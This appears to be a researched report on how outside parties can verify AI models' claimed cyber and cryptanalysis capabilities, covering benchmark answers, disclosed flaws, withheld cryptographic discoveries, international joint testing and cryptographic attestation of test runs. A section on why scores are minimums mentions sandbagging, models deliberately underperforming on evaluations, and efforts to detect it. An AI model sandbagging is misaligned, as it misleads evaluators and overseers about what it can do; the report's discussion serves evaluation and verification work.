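Anyone can check a published CyberGym answer without access to the model, because the answer is a file that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. China Mobile could publish the 1,452 files behind TieYing's 96.35% score with little harm, since maintainers have already fixed the flaws. The files would prove that the answers were right, but not that TieYing produced them without help from its engineers, an internet search or memorised fixes.

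A sceptic may also question a benchmark because of who wrote it. According to Anthropic, security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, the benchmark on which GLM-5.3 did worst relative to its American rivals. A Chinese official could use their involvement as an excuse to dismiss GLM-5.3's scores. It is not evidence of bias, though, since universities and a German research institute developed the benchmark and Z.ai chose to report its scores on it.

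Software maintainers can confirm a newly discovered flaw without any agreement between governments. Microsoft acknowledged three flaws that 360 had reported, although the two companies are on opposite sides of the rivalry. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that 1,097 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's disclosure record were of medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. If maintainers confirm a 40-year-old flaw in heavily used code, that is good evidence of skill, because many people have had the chance to find it, but an equally old flaw in code that nobody reads is weaker evidence.

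Maintainers can't see how much of the work a model did, how many false alarms came before the real flaw, or what the search cost. An observer could learn all this by choosing a program at random and watching the system search it. Neither 360 nor Z.ai appears to have offered such a demonstration.

### A discovery that only governments could check

Anthropic published the cryptographic weaknesses it found in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see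 it recover keys within hours. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed. Computer-checked proofs can help with such results, but experts still have to judge whether the proof addresses the right question.

The companies handled the December discoveries very differently. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI made their joint statement on December 5, withholding their methods and the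 exact dates of their discoveries.

Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. British experts may have worked through the mathematics themselves or relied on an American assessment. Either way, the British confirmation may be enough for an ally, but a Chinese ministry would probably treat two close intelligence partners as little better than one source.

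The later actions of companies and governments are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will take money and engineers' time. But they would have had to replace it eventually, so a company that was bluffing would lose only the extra money and time needed to do it early. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to new cryptography by the end of 2030. It may not expect attacks soon, or it may think most organisations can't move any faster.

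Secrecy made the announcement harder to interpret. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened their mathematical basis. People online speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Anthropic had also published unrelated research on two post-quantum algorithms on November 30, which added to the confusion.

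If the companies had found a complete break of a signature scheme, they could prove it without revealing the method. A sceptical government would create a new key, keep the secret part and ask the companies to forge a signature. A valid forgery would prove the break, though it would also reveal which scheme was weak. This test would not work for a discovery that makes an attack easier but still impractical.

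The companies' announcement is evidence that American laboratories have unreleased models that can help find new mathematical attacks. But because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders cannot estimate how far ahead of Chinese laboratories the American ones are. The announcement may also help the Chinese laboratories catch up, since they now know that the older algorithms have weaknesses to find.

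### Why a score is a minimum

If a model honestly completes a task, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, it may still succeed with a better harness, a larger budget or another attempt. Kimi K3, for example, ran code of its own choosing on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If it had the same chance $p$ on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 with probability

$$(1-p)^{41},$$

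which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 7%. The result is therefore good evidence only that the success rate was below about 7% in that setup. A different setup could produce a higher rate.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has run an exercise comparing ten ways to detect it. A developer could likewise weaken a model before releasing it, if it or its government wanted to hide an ability. Military planners should therefore be careful about treating a rival's published score as the limit of what the rival can do.

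Memorisation and cheating, by contrast, inflate scores. A model that recalls the answers may do much worse on unfamiliar code, so its score does not establish a minimum for its performance there.

The gap between two scores is even less certain. In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and the Anthropic entry scored 78%. If both scores are minimums, the real gap could be larger or smaller than 24 points. Testers can at least check whether a comparison holds when they change the settings. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used 96 tasks instead of 70, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same American models. This makes the estimated lag on short tasks more reliable than either model's score alone.

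### Secret tasks and public ones

Keeping tasks secret makes them harder for models to memorise, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The security company depthfirst could report faulty CyberGym tasks because anyone can download the benchmark. If a similar fault lowered a model's score on UK AISI's private tasks, only the institute and its partners could find it.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise from Canada's AI safety institute in which testers would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as sensitive cyber datasets. A foreign reader could then judge whether the method was sound, but would still have to trust that the testers had applied it properly.

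Testers could also keep tasks secret at first and publish them later. UK AISI, for example, could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of 50 new tasks today, use them for a year and then release them. Outsiders could then confirm that the tasks had not changed, look for faults and rerun any model still available. The institute would lose little by releasing them, because old tasks soon become too easy. According to Axios, Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

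Some tasks would still be too dangerous to release. A realistic copy of a power company's network could help an attacker long after it had stopped being a useful test.

Eighteen of the 110 web flaws in AgentCyberRange were undisclosed when the researchers built it, so models could not have memorised solutions to them. The tasks are now public, so later models may have seen them in training.

### Joint tests, without China

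Government institutes set up an international network in 2024 and have been testing models together since shortly afterwards. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

An early exercise used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which every institute could run for itself. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the exercise included 40 cyber tasks in which the models had to take actions and more than 130,000 security-related prompts.

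*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in which Britain led the cyber part. The named participants did not include the United States or China. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes wanted to learn how to test, so they kept the two models anonymous and varied settings such as the token budget, instructions and available tools.

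Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and one model also did worse when the testers made its output more random. Results also varied between attempts. On an easier set of 79 capture-the-flag tasks, one model solved 45 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 39. If the first model had an even chance of solving each of its 45, two institutes that each ran the set once would disagree on about 22 tasks without either making a mistake. The institutes would disagree on fewer if some of those tasks were nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

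Seah and colleagues also found that neither model gained much from more than a million tokens per task. One often used up its budget on the harder tasks, but doubling the budget barely helped. UK AISI and Irregular later found, however, that testers need large budgets to see what newer models can do. Institutes that agree on a common method therefore have to keep retesting it.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep useful logs. The network plans further guidance, especially on models that act on their own. Chinese testers can follow published guidance without joining the network, but following it would not give them access to Mythos.

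China and the United States could start with a much smaller project. Each could run GLM-5.3 on the same public tasks and exchange the logs. Neither would reveal a secret, because the model and the tasks are public. If the scores matched, Beijing would have less reason to suspect the American harness when CAISI next reported a score for a closed model. If the scores differed, the two countries could look for the cause in the logs. There is no sign that they have tried this.

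### Proving how a test was run

A developer could also use technical methods to prove what happened in a test without revealing its model. It would first publish cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the harness and the tasks, so that others would notice if it later changed them. It would then have to show that the reported answers came from the model with those weights.

An inspector whom both sides accept could repeat a random sample of the runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer had faked 10% of its results, an inspector who checked 22 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one fake. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so the developer would also have to record the random choices in each run. Even then, small differences between computers can change the text, so the inspector would need a rule for how much difference to accept.

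Another option is to use a secure chip, which runs the test in a protected area and signs a record of the software and weights it loaded. This keeps the weights private, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Many of these chips come from American companies, so a Chinese ministry might not accept the signature, and an American agency might be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip.

A third method, the zero-knowledge proof, proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else about the model or requiring trust in a chip. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at The Last Ones, so proving every step of ten attempts would be impractical with current methods.

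None of these methods would stop a developer from running the whole test 20 times and proving only the best result. To prevent that, the developer would have to register each run before starting it. Even an honest, fully proven run could contain memorised answers. No tester in these cases appears to have used secure chips or zero-knowledge proofs to convince a foreign government.
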